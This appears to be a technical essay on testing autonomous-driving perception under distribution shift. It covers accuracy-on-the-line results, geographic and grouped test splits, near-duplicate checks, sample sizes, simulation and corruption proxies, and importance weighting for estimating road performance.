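The tumour images are an exception in Miller and colleagues' results. Their main finding is that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on shifted data as well, and with striking regularity. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. The points lay close to a line of the form

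$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy})+b$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, which stretches out the scale near 0% and 100%. The fit explained 99.6% of the variance for a re-collected version of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. For small photographs with artificial fog it explained 99.0%. Changing the architecture, the settings or the amount of training data moved a model along the line and hardly ever off it.

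The same pattern appears in at least one case with driving data. Caine, Roelofs and colleagues (2021), in *Pseudo-labeling for Scalable 3D Object Detection*, trained 3D detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset and tested them in Kirkland, where the weather is rainier and the LiDAR data are noisier than in the training cities. A detector's score on the original data predicted its Kirkland score almost perfectly. In the mapping results above, all six methods also rank in the same order on the original nuScenes split as in new areas, even though most of them lost more than half their score.

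This is good evidence for using validation scores to rank similar models, but it does not support using them to predict how accurate a model will be after a shift. The next table applies two invented shifts to the formula, both with a = 1. In each, the familiar accuracy predicts the shifted accuracy perfectly.

| Familiar accuracy | Shifted accuracy, b = −0.5 | Shifted accuracy, b = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
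| 90% | 78% | 41% |
| 95% | 87% | 56% |
| 99% | 97% | 80% |

A developer can't tell from the validation set which column applies. Finding a and b takes several models and labelled data from the shifted conditions. The developer can then use the line to predict how the next model will do under the same shift, and Miller and colleagues suggest that performance under similar shifts will often follow a line too.

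They also offer a simple theory to explain the line. In it, each of two classes produces inputs scattered around a centre. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the scatter by γ, and moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier in many dimensions, the slope a is then close to α/γ. If fog halved the distance between the centres and left the scatter unchanged, a classifier with 95% accuracy would fall to 79%, and one with 99% would fall to 88%.

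The theory assumes that the random direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier, and an attacker who knows the model can choose a direction for which the linear relationship fails. The theory also assumes that the spread of the data keeps its shape. Miller and colleagues tested this assumption by adding noise to photographs. The linear fit explained 93% of the variance when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, but 44% when the noise was independent in every pixel. Sensor noise in the dark is closer to the independent kind, at least before the camera processes the image, so daytime rankings of models may not carry over to night.

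Later work found cases where higher accuracy on familiar data goes with lower accuracy on shifted data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that, on several real datasets, the models that performed best on shifted data sometimes performed less well on familiar data. Anyone who selects models by validation score will discard these and so can't discover that they do better on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identified a sufficient cause. The reversal can occur when the training data are noisy and the inputs contain nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the true label. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier's error on shifted data can be large under these conditions.

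Sanchez and colleagues' results for LiDAR return strength show the reversal in driving data, after a change of sensor. In Kirkland, the main changes were the place and the weather, and the ranking stayed the same. The cases are few, but they suggest that a validation ranking is more trustworthy when the vehicle moves to a new city with the same sensors than when the sensors change.

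## How to build test sets that reveal the shift

A test set can reveal a drop in performance only in conditions it contains, so its builders have to choose those conditions before they see any scores. They define the operational design domain (ODD) as a set of measurable conditions and estimate how often each occurs. Next they decide which recordings must stay in the same split, split the data and check for near-duplicates. They then make each slice large enough and seal the final set.

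Ordinary practice can be much looser. *Challenges in Designing Datasets and Validation for Autonomous Driving* (Uřičář, Hurych and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical process, drawing on work at the car supplier Valeo. A team lists the countries, weather and objects to cover, records video, samples frames arbitrarily, and splits them at random or, at best, so that each part has the same mix of classes. After training, engineers look for failures on the test set and add similar images to the training data.

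### Measurable conditions

An ODD that permits "light fog" is hard to test against, because two people may classify the same recording differently. The table gives measurable definitions of some common conditions, with example thresholds.

| Vague condition | Measurable version | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Light fog | Visibility of at least 100 m | Visibility sensor, or landmarks at known distances |
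| Night | Sun more than 6° below the horizon, with street lighting in lux | Date, time and position; light meter |
| Low sun | Sun lower than 15° and within 30° of the direction of travel | Date, time, position and heading |
| Rain | Millimetres per hour, and whether the road is wet | Rain gauge and inspection of the images |
| "Our vehicles" | Camera height, focal length, LiDAR model, software version | Vehicle records |

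*SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022), a synthetic driving dataset, records the time of day as the sun's altitude and gives cloud, rain and fog a numerical strength. It then groups ranges of these values under labels such as "night". Because the dataset keeps the numbers, an evaluator can later move the boundary between labels without relabelling anything.

*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that nominal intensity alone does not show whether a simulated rain test is usable. An evaluator also has to check that the simulated rain is realistic and that the perception system responds to it as it does to real rain.

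### How often each condition occurs

A test set may contain far more fog than the road does, as long as the evaluator scores fog separately and corrects for its frequency afterwards:

$$\hat R_{\text{road}}=\sum_s w_s\,\hat r_s$$

Here r̂ₛ is the miss rate measured in slice s, and wₛ is the share of the road's pedestrians in that slice. In the earlier fog example, the road miss rate falls from 7.6% to 3.4% if 5% of pedestrians appear in fog instead of 20%. If the share is known only to lie between those two values, the estimate should be the whole range from 3.4% to 7.6%. The miss rate within fog doesn't depend on the share.

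Leaving out the weights is a mistake when engineers have searched for hard cases. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that scenarios selected to expose failures don't directly show how often they occur in operation. A set of hard cases can show that a detector fails, but the detector's average score on that set does not measure its miss rate on any road.

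### Which recordings stay together

A grouped split keeps all samples from the same drive, place, city, vehicle or date together, in either the training set or the test set. The right grouping depends on what the developer wants to claim.

| Group held out | Claim that the score supports | What training and test still share |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Works on new drives along known streets | Streets, vehicles, seasons |
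| Place | Works on new streets in known cities | Cities, vehicles, seasons |
| City | Works in a particular city that supplied no training data | Vehicles, often seasons |
| Vehicle | Works on another car, or another model if the whole model is held out | Streets, seasons |
| Date | Works in later months, if all test dates follow the training dates | Streets, vehicles |

Holding out two kinds of group at once uses up data quickly. Suppose ten cars have each recorded the same amount in each of ten districts, and the test is meant to estimate performance for a new car in a new district. Holding out two cars and two districts leaves 64% of the data for training and only 4% for the test. Half of the remaining 32% comes from known cars in new districts and can be used to measure the effect of place alone. The other half comes from new cars in known districts and can be used to measure the effect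 of the vehicle alone.

A split by place also needs a gap between its regions. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) re-splits NAVSIMv1, a benchmark for networks that plan driving directly from sensor data. In the original split, 89.6% of the test scenes lay within 4 m of a training scene. In the new split, only 0.20% did, all at the borders between regions.

*The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which introduces the KITScenes dataset, leaves at least 50 m between the test areas and all other areas, and 40 m between training and validation. These gaps prevent the splits from sharing road surface, but cameras 50 m apart can still see the same church tower. A gap as long as the camera's useful range would be safer for mapping, because recognising a landmark can help a network recall the road.

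### New streets or new cities

The NAVSIMv1 split includes all four of its cities in training, validation and test, and spreads junctions, roundabouts and motorways across the three sets. This suits a company that will record in every city before it launches there. A good score supports the claim that the company's system works on unrecorded streets in those cities, with the same vehicles and in the same seasons as the recordings. Balancing the sets removes most other differences between them, so the score gives very little evidence of how the system would perform in a fifth city.

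*CityGen* (2026) tests the harder case by training on all the Singapore scenes of nuScenes and testing detection, segmentation and planning on all the Boston scenes. It uses a model trained on both cities as an approximate upper limit, which is fair only if that model's Boston training scenes are not among the test scenes. A carmaker whose customers can drive anywhere needs this kind of test. But the result covers only one pair of cities, and an unusual one, since traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston.

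Running both tests is worthwhile where the data allow it. *Uncertainty-Instructed Structure Injection for Generalizable HD Map Construction* (2025) does so for online mapping, training a separate model for each split, and describes the split by city as the larger change in distribution. In Lilja and colleagues' tests on Argoverse 2, MapTRv2 scored about 10 points lower in new cities than on new streets in known ones. A developer could use that difference as a rough estimate of how much recording in the new city would improve the score, although the test roads also differ.

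### Near-duplicates

A split by drive or GPS position relies on records that may be wrong, for example when one recording enters the database under two names. The machine-learning engineers interviewed by Babu and colleagues therefore recommended splitting by rule and then adding a similarity check. One participant would also leave out any new image that is similar to one already in the dataset. This reduces labelling work but changes how often each condition appears.

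The cheapest check uses a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when the picture changes little. A common version shrinks the image to a small grey square, keeps its 64 coarsest patterns of light and dark, and writes a 1 for each pattern stronger than the median and a 0 for the rest. The Hamming distance between two images is the number of bits that differ. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of discarded computer hardware, treats images as near-duplicates when at most 6 of the 64 bits differ. It defines the leakage rate as

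$$L=\frac{\text{test images whose near-duplicate group also appears in training}}{\text{all test images}}$$

For a random split of its images L is 0.75, and for its grouped split L is zero.

That zero follows from how the method forms its groups, and it makes the result look slightly better than it is. The method picks an image as a centre and groups everything within 6 bits of it. An image 6 bits from the centre can therefore be very close to another image that is 7 bits from the centre and so belongs to a different group. Linking every close pair and keeping each chain of linked images in one group fixes this. In driving video, though, each frame resembles the next, so a loose threshold can chain an entire drive, or several drives, into one group.

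The threshold also needs to be set on driving images, and an engineer has to look at pairs near it before trusting it. Most road images have a light sky above a dark road, so images of two different empty motorways can have nearly the same hash. This makes accidental matches more likely than they would be if the 64 bits were independent coin tosses. In that case, two unrelated images would come within 6 bits of each other about 4.5 times in a trillion. Splitting 100,000 images 70 to 30 gives 2.1 billion pairs to compare, so even one accidental match would be unlikely.

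*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) suggests a way to test the leakage check. It starts from a careful 70–30 split of Cirrus, a driving dataset from Silicon Valley, then moves test images into the training set 10% at a time and computes the hash distance for every pair of images. Since the experimenters know which images they moved, they can count how many the check finds.

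Embeddings (numerical summaries such as CLIP's) can match two images of the same scene even when a change of viewpoint would alter the hash. But they may also wrongly match images of two different streets at dusk.

### An experiment with structured splits

Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, measured how much a similarity-based split improves a validation score. They used photographs of wheat fields, drone video of cities and microscope images of blood cells. None of this is driving data, but the drone video is the closest to it because neighbouring frames show the same streets.

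The method first groups images that share a video or another known source. An image with no known source starts as its own group. The method then averages the embeddings in each group, links groups whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and puts each cluster of linked groups entirely on one side of the split. It places large clusters first, in the arrangement that best preserves the mix of classes, and then fills the remaining space with small ones.

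To measure leakage, Patil and colleagues compared each validation image with its most similar training image, using embeddings from the DINOv2 network. They counted a pair as near-duplicates if its cosine similarity was above 0.95. On the drone images, the structured split reduced leakage by 98.5% compared with a random split. The method separates images by similarity, which partly guarantees a large reduction, so the detection scores are better evidence. The table shows them for YOLOv8n, a small detector, with ordinary training.

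| Images | Split | Validation mAP | Test mAP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | Random | 80.0 | 61.5 | 18.5 |
| Wheat | Structured | 70.0 | 62.5 | 7.5 |
| Drone | Random | 38.0 | 29.1 | 8.9 |
| Drone | Structured | 30.6 | 29.2 | 1.4 |
| Blood cells | Random | 92.4 | 85.6 | 6.8 |
| Blood cells | Structured | 87.2 | 87.5 | −0.3 |

With the structured split, the validation scores fall by 5 to 10 points, while the test scores barely change. So the split mostly made the validation score more accurate and had little effect on the detector. The scores have no error ranges, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

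The wheat result matters most for driving. The wheat test images come from Asian sites that supplied no training or validation images, and a gap of 7.5 points remained after the near-duplicates were removed. Removing leakage corrects the score for places in the collection, but developers still have to test in other places to know how a model performs there.

### How many encounters each slice needs

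The evaluator should count encounters, where an encounter is one person the car passes once, however many frames show them. The evaluator also has to define a miss for a whole encounter, for instance as a failure to detect the person before the car is within stopping distance of them.

Uřičář and colleagues similarly argue that the measure should fit the task. Coarse detection of a pedestrian is enough to start braking. But for a lane line, a segmentation with breaks in it can have a higher overlap score than a thin but continuous one, even though the breaks make a solid line look dashed.

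Suppose a detector handles n independent encounters without a miss. If its true miss rate were p, the probability of that happening would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 encounters, the limit is about 1%. To estimate a miss rate near p to within a margin e, the usual formula is

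$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p\,(1-p)}{e^2}$$

For p = 0.30 and e = 0.05 this gives 323. The table adds other common aims, all at 95% confidence.

| Aim | Independent encounters |
|---|---|
| Show a miss rate below 1%, with no misses | 300 |
| Show a miss rate below 1%, with one miss | 473 |
| Show a miss rate below 0.1%, with no misses | 3,000 |
| Estimate a rate near 30% to within 5 points | 323 |
| Estimate a rate near 2% to within 1 point | 753 |
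| Have an 80% chance of telling 30% from 20% | 290 in each condition |

The total number of encounters needed grows quickly with the number of slices. Four levels of light, four kinds of weather and three road types make 48 combinations, or about 15,500 encounters at 323 each. If a developer tests all 48 for a miss rate below 1%, a 95% confidence limit in each slice is also too weak, because a detector with a true miss rate of 1% in every slice could pass two or three of them by luck. To keep the chance of any such false pass below 5%, each slice needs about 680 encounters without a miss. Most teams will have to test only the combinations that are common on their routes or that they have reason to fear.

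Rare weather also increases the driving time needed to record a test set. If a car meets five pedestrians an hour in fog and fog covers 2% of driving hours, then 320 encounters take 64 hours of fog, or 3,200 hours of driving on random days. Sending cars out when the forecast predicts fog avoids most of that driving, but the sample may over-represent the kinds of fog that forecasters predict well. Encounters from a single foggy morning share one fog bank, so they carry less information than the same number spread over a winter.

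Testing a detector on thousands of pedestrians in one new city gives a precise result for that city but almost no guarantee for the next. If the detector passes in one randomly chosen city, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of cities where it would fail is 95%. If it passes in six randomly chosen cities, the limit falls to 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%.

### Sealing the final set

A final test set stays informative only while nobody uses it to make choices, so the developer needs two sets of shifted data. Engineers can examine failures in the first as often as they like, while someone outside the team holds the labels for the second and returns only scores. KITScenes does this for mapping by withholding all map data for its test areas.

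When a team adds images to the training data because they resemble test images the model got wrong, as in the process that Uřičář and colleagues describe, the test set is no longer independent of training, even if the test images themselves are never used for training. The test set then measures how well the team has repaired known failures. At that point, it makes sense to use it as a development set and record a new final test set. If the team logs every evaluation, with the model version and the reason for the evaluation, an outsider can judge how much tuning a score reflects.

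New test sets can be slow to make. NAVSIMv2 tests planners on artificial views rebuilt from real recordings. According to *Don't Test Where You Trained*, a geographic test set for NAVSIMv2 would need new renderings, which take one to two hours per scene.

### What the standards ask

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working detector misses a pedestrian in fog. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know them and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to show that the risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable and search for unknown ones, so a test set that only resamples familiar conditions is not enough. Lambertenghi and colleagues say that researchers still need to turn the standard's objectives into measurable criteria for particular claims.

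ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, deals with datasets more directly. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm (2025) explain how they apply it. Developers map each safety requirement and each part of the ODD to requirements on the data. They then design, build, verify, validate and maintain the dataset, and keep a record that links every requirement to the evidence for it.

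The specification lists properties that a dataset should have, including representativeness and traceability. Abbaspour and colleagues give examples for two of them, completeness and independence. A dataset is incomplete if the ODD includes night and the dataset doesn't. Datasets are not independent if consecutive video frames are divided between them, or if all the data come from the same streets, weather and traffic. On this reading, a random split of frames is inadequate, and so is a careful split of one city's summer recordings if the vehicle will drive elsewhere or in winter.

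Abbaspour and colleagues describe existing standards as high-level guidance. The developer still has to choose the gap between regions, the similarity threshold and the number of encounters per slice, and defend each choice.

### Four sources of shifted data

| Source | Cost | Realism | Control | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New recordings | High: driving, waiting for weather, labelling | Highest | Low: place and time only | Few rare encounters; different scenes in each condition |
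| Other public datasets | Low | High, but for someone else's vehicle | None | New cameras, labels and classes mixed with the shift of interest |
| Synthetic corruptions | Very low | Varies by condition | High: same scene and labels, chosen severity | The altered image does not affect the detector as real weather does |
| Simulation | Medium: labels are free, but good scenes and sensor models are not | Lowest in appearance | Highest: weather, traffic and route | The artificial look is itself a shift |

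*S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much effort new recordings take. The team drove about 700 km around Beijing over five winter weeks and labelled 1,604 frames in fog, which is only about 24 sequences at the dataset's average of 67 frames per sequence. By comparison, SHIFT, made with the CARLA simulator, has 2.5 million labelled frames from more than 70 hours of simulated driving.

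Real recordings of some situations cannot be obtained. Uřičář and colleagues give the example of a toddler sitting behind a parking car, which is illegal to stage in most countries. The test set then has to use a dummy or a simulator, whose realism is uncertain.

### Do corruption scores predict real losses?

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested many segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes. They scored each network on Cityscapes images altered with 15 types of synthetic corruption, at the middle of five severity levels, and on ACDC photographs taken in bad weather. They then correlated the two sets of scores across networks.

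| Artificial damage | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The low figure for night is expected, because the usual "brightness" corruption makes images lighter rather than darker. The fog result is more worrying, since performance in artificial fog explains only 12% of the variance in performance between networks in real fog (0.349²). Overlaid pictures of frost predicted performance in real fog better than the artificial fog did.

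The overall correlation of 0.759 does not justify Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that researchers needn't photograph shifted conditions. Miller and colleagues found that a generally stronger network tends to score higher on every test, so the 0.759 would have to exceed the correlation between clear-weather scores and scores in real bad weather. A correlation between networks also doesn't show how much their scores will drop. If every network lost 10 points in artificial snow and 30 in real snow, the correlation could still be perfect.

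Wang, Yang and colleagues trained detectors on clear recordings, then compared their scores on recordings of real bad weather with their scores on clear recordings with simulated damage. The table gives average precision for cars that are moderately difficult to detect, with a range across the simulation methods.

| Detector | Condition | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera (SMOKE) | Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8–31.4 |
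| Camera (SMOKE) | Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4–22.4 |
| Camera (SMOKE) | Fog | 7.9 | 22.7–30.6 |
| LiDAR (PointPillars) | Light snow | 54.1 | 15.1–33.2 |
| LiDAR (PointPillars) | Moderate snow | 58.2 | 18.6–33.2 |
| LiDAR (PointPillars) | Fog | 37.6 | 24.4 |

The camera ranges exclude *Robo3D*, whose camera score is 38.8 in every condition, probably because it corrupts only point clouds. Simulated fog therefore looks far too mild for the camera, and simulated snow looks far too harsh for LiDAR.

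However, the real and simulated tests use different streets, which probably explains part of the LiDAR result. With one simulation method, the detector scores exactly 33.2 in light snow, moderate snow and bright light, which suggests that the method hardly changed the scans. If so, the detector scores about 33 on the original scans of those scenes and more than 50 in real snow, so the cars on the snowy streets must be easier to detect. To find out whether a simulation predicts the loss in score caused by real snow, an evaluator needs a clear and a snowy recording of the same route, and should apply the simulation to the clear one.

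### Do simulators predict real losses?

In the simulated dataset SHIFT, the mAP of the detector Faster R-CNN fell from 46.9 on clear days to 41.3 in rain, 21.0 in fog and 15.4 at night. The simulator can vary one condition in small steps, so an engineer can find how thick the fog must be before a detector starts to fail. This is rarely possible with a set of real foggy images.

Sun, Segu and colleagues checked these results against BDD100K with three detectors and three segmentation networks. They found similar trends across conditions and the same ranking of methods, and concluded that findings from SHIFT carry over to real data. Their figures for calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy, suggest a narrower conclusion. For an ordinary segmentation network, the average mismatch rose sharply from clear days to night in both datasets, from 3.3% to 64.7% in SHIFT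 and from 9.6% to 48.6% in BDD100K. In rain, it rose to 64.3% in SHIFT but fell to 7.7% in BDD100K. The simulated effect of night carried over to real data but the effect of rain did not, and finding this out required real images.

There is less evidence from whole vehicles. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) ran 9,726 simulated scenarios in its main experiment and a small number of trials with a real car. Perception also degraded in the real trials, as expected from simulation. This result supports the direction of the effect more than its size. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception.

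Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving tests. They distinguish false confidence, when a system passes in simulation but fails on the road, from false alarms, when it fails in simulation but passes on the road. They call for benchmarks that run the same scenarios in both settings and report all four combinations of pass and fail. Running more simulations reduces random error but doesn't replace this comparison, because all the runs share the simulator's mistakes. If the simulated fog is too thin, for example, 10,000 passes in it could all be misleading for the same reason.

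Paired tests also make an imperfect simulator useful. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses a statistical method called control variates, which for a miss rate works as follows. The evaluator tests n real encounters, simulates the same n, and then simulates many more of the same kind. The estimate is

$$\hat R=\bar m_{\text{real}}+\beta\,\big(\bar m_{\text{sim, all}}-\bar m_{\text{sim, paired}}\big)$$

Each m̄ is a miss rate, and β is a constant that the evaluator fits to the pairs. If the paired encounters are easier than usual, the bracket is positive and raises the estimate. A simulator that consistently produces too many misses adds about the same amount to both terms in the bracket, so its bias cancels. With many extra simulations, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results for the same encounter. At ρ = 0.7, 320 real encounters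 would give about the same precision as 630 without simulation.

*Sim2Val* reports high correlations for one driving policy on measures such as how well the car keeps to the centre of its lane. The correlation for missed pedestrians in fog could be much lower, and Agnihotri and colleagues' figures can't be used to estimate it because they compare networks rather than encounters. If ρ is 0.3, adding the simulations to the 320 real encounters makes the estimate only about as precise as 350 real encounters alone would.

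## How to estimate performance on the road from unlabelled data

A fleet records far more images than anyone can label, so a developer often has labelled validation data and a large unlabelled sample from the road. These are enough to test whether the road images differ from the validation images. Estimating the detector's miss rate on the road also requires an assumption about how labels relate to images there.

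### Testing whether the two samples differ

The classifier that estimates the Ben-David divergence can also serve as a two-sample test. An engineer trains it to tell validation images from road images, using equal numbers of each, and measures its accuracy on images held back from training. If both samples come from the same distribution, the accuracy should be close to 50%. The best possible classifier has an accuracy of

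$$a=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\sup_B\big|P_{\text{train}}(B)-P_{\text{deploy}}(B)\big|$$

where B again ranges over all sets of inputs. In the earlier fog example, fog covers 1% of the validation data and 20% of the road, so the largest difference is 0.19 and the best accuracy is 59.5%. A real classifier may miss some differences, so its accuracy gives only a lower limit on the size of the shift.

If the samples don't differ, the classifier's accuracy on N independent images has a standard deviation of 1/(2√N). For 4,000 images, the 95% margin is about 1.5 points either side of 50%, so an accuracy of 59.5% would be clear evidence of a shift. However, frames from one drive are not independent, and the classifier can learn to recognise the drive. It would then separate even two samples from the same streets and week. Training the classifier on some drives and testing it on others prevents this.

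A kernel two-sample test compares embeddings instead. A kernel k gives a high value to two images whose embeddings are close together. Writing x and x′ for validation images and y and y′ for road images, the test computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two samples of images is zero if images are on average as similar across the samples as within them. To test whether the measured MMD could be due to chance, the engineer shuffles the images between the samples many times and recomputes it. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the original. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) applies this test to a network's embeddings. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in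 Medical Images* (2023) also trains the kernel, which measures the similarity between images, on one part of the images before testing on another. For driving data, the engineer should shuffle whole drives rather than single images.

A p-value is a poor measure of how large a shift is. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, tested two artificial shifts, one confined to a small region and one affecting almost everything. Both had a p-value of 0.012, the smallest possible with the number of shuffles they used. The classifier's accuracy is more useful to report because it differed between the two, at 53.1% for the small shift and 64.9% for the large one.

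### Why a detectable difference may not matter

A two-sample test measures how far the inputs have changed, but not how well the detector handles them. If the detector in the fog example missed 2% of pedestrians in both conditions, the test would give the same result. A repainted bonnet at the bottom of every frame could raise the classifier's accuracy to nearly 100% without affecting pedestrian detection.

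Harmless differences also occur in real data. *Failing Loudly* (2018) found a statistically significant shift between the standard training and test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is supposed to be split at random, but judged it not worrying. In Lu and colleagues' road tests, a classifier could distinguish data from two different weeks with 53.4% accuracy, but the rate of the driving event they were measuring differed only slightly, at 6.24% and 6.08%.

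The test can also miss a shift that matters. If the share of pedestrians in fog rose from 1% to 3%, the best classifier would reach 51% accuracy, which is within the margin of error for 4,000 images, but the miss rate would rise by about a quarter, from 2.28% to 2.84%.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting uses the validation labels to estimate the risk on the road. Let r(x) again be the expected loss at input x. Under covariate shift it is the same in both settings, so

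$$R_{\text{deploy}}(f)=\int r(x)\,P_{\text{deploy}}(x)\,dx=\int r(x)\,\frac{P_{\text{deploy}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}\,P_{\text{train}}(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

The importance weight w(x) is the ratio of the input's probability in deployment to its probability in training, P_train(x). The developer multiplies each validation loss by its weight and takes the average. This estimate is valid only if every input that occurs on the road can also occur in training, because the weight divides by P_train(x).

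Suppose the validation set has 10,000 images with one pedestrian in each, and 100 of the images are foggy.

| Condition | Images | Weight | Misses | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,900 | 0.80 / 0.99 = 0.81 | 198 | 160 |
| Fog | 100 | 0.20 / 0.01 = 20 | 30 | 600 |

The estimate is 760 / 10,000, or 7.6%, which equals the true road miss rate in the example. Its 95% interval is roughly 6% to 9%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 foggy images, whose miss rate has a margin of error of 9 percentage points.

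A common summary of how much information the weighting costs is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx 2{,}150$$

This depends only on the weights, and here it is too optimistic because most of the weighted misses come from the 100 foggy images. For this detector, about 820 labelled images drawn at random from the road would give an equally narrow interval without assuming covariate shift. If the foggy images come from only a few drives, the weighted estimate's interval is even wider.

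The developer also has to estimate the weights. The classifier from the two-sample test can supply them. If it trained on equal numbers of images and its output h(x) is an accurate probability that image x came from the road, the weight is

$$w(x)=\frac{h(x)}{1-h(x)}$$

A foggy image should get h = 0.952 and therefore a weight of 20. When h is near 1, a small error in it changes the weight a lot. If the classifier gave foggy images 0.97 instead, their weight would be 32 and the estimated miss rate would be 11.3%. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but pulls it back towards the validation score.

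An alternative is to weight whole slices by the share of road images in each. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that choosing slices for their relevance to the model's loss avoids estimating a ratio over every feature. The repainted bonnet would then not affect the weights. But the slices have to capture everything that affects the miss rate, including how thick the fog is.

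Because images contain different numbers of pedestrians, the developer should weight both the misses and the pedestrians in each validation image, then divide the total weighted misses by the total weighted pedestrians to estimate the miss rate. Counting the pedestrians that the detector reports on the road would not work instead, because that count leaves out the ones it misses.

### Conditions that the validation set lacks

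Now suppose that 10% of the road's pedestrians appear in snow, 20% in fog and 70% in clear air, and that the detector misses half of those in snow. The true miss rate is

0.70 × 2% + 0.20 × 30% + 0.10 × 50% = 12.4%.

The validation set contains no snowy images, so the weight for snow would require dividing by zero, and there would be no image to apply it to. If the developer's weather classifier has only the classes "clear" and "fog" and labels the snowy images "clear", the estimate is still 7.6%, with an interval of 6% to 9%. The weights still average 1 and the effective sample size is still 2,150, so nothing in the calculation shows that the estimate is wrong.

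The best check is to look at the road images that the two-sample classifier is most certain came from the road. If they show snow, the developer can report the range of miss rates that the validation data supports. Pedestrians in clear weather and fog contribute 7.4 percentage points to the miss rate, and those in snow contribute between 0 and 10, so the estimate is 7.4% to 17.4% until someone labels images of snow.

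### A trial on real road tests

Lu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company Didi combined a two-sample test with importance weighting on real road tests. They wanted to compare versions of a driving system without mistaking easier traffic for better driving. Their main dataset contains about 177,000 recordings, each 10 to 15 seconds long, of another road user cutting in front of the car. A network summarises each recording in 64 numbers, using the road layout and the road users' movements and sizes, but not camera images or point clouds.

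With the software version fixed, a classifier could identify the week of a recording with 53.3% accuracy and the region with 66.5%. For small shifts, such as those between weeks, the method searches for groups of similar scenes that are more common in one period than in the other. It weights each group by the ratio of its frequencies in the two periods, up to a cap, and gives all other scenes a weight of 1. The groups it found included U-turns, cut-ins by large vehicles and temporary roadworks.

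They then used one week's recordings to estimate how often uncomfortable driving occurred in two later weeks. After weighting, the estimates had relative errors of 0.96% and 0.50% compared with the measured rates. This metric describes driving rather than detector accuracy. It records whether a discomfort score, which the vehicle calculates from recorded movements, exceeds a threshold, so measuring it in the later weeks didn't require the human labels needed to measure a miss rate. The recorded movements come from the vehicle's own logs, so a pedestrian the perception system missed would probably be absent from the data.

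In a second trial, Lu and colleagues used all kinds of traffic scenes, about 90,000 a day. Applying the first day's rate directly to the next two days gave errors of 4.21% and 6.49%, which weighting reduced to 0.63% and 0.97%. I doubt that the method is this precise. The event occurred in about 1.1% of scenes, so even with 90,000 independent scenes, the 95% margin of error on a day's measured rate is about 6% of that rate. Even perfect weights would not reliably bring the estimate within 1%, and the original differences between the days could be due to chance.

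The method has not yet corrected a large shift. It stops when the classifier's accuracy is well above 60%, because so many scenes then differ that searching for particular groups is of little use. It therefore can't correct the comparison between regions, where a correction would matter most. The results also depend on the embedding. When Lu and colleagues used an embedding of 128 numbers instead of 64, the method found no groups to reweight.

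### Estimates from confidence and agreement

Other methods estimate performance from the model's own outputs on road data. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as its estimated accuracy, which fails if the model is overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) argues from a theoretical analysis that such methods tend to overestimate performance under shift.

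*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) proposes estimating the error rate with a confidence threshold. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier is wrong on 5% of validation images. The developer finds the confidence below which 5% of those images fall, say 0.71. If 12% of the unlabelled road images fall below 0.71, the estimated error rate on the road is 12%. The paper reports that this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones in tests on image and text classification.

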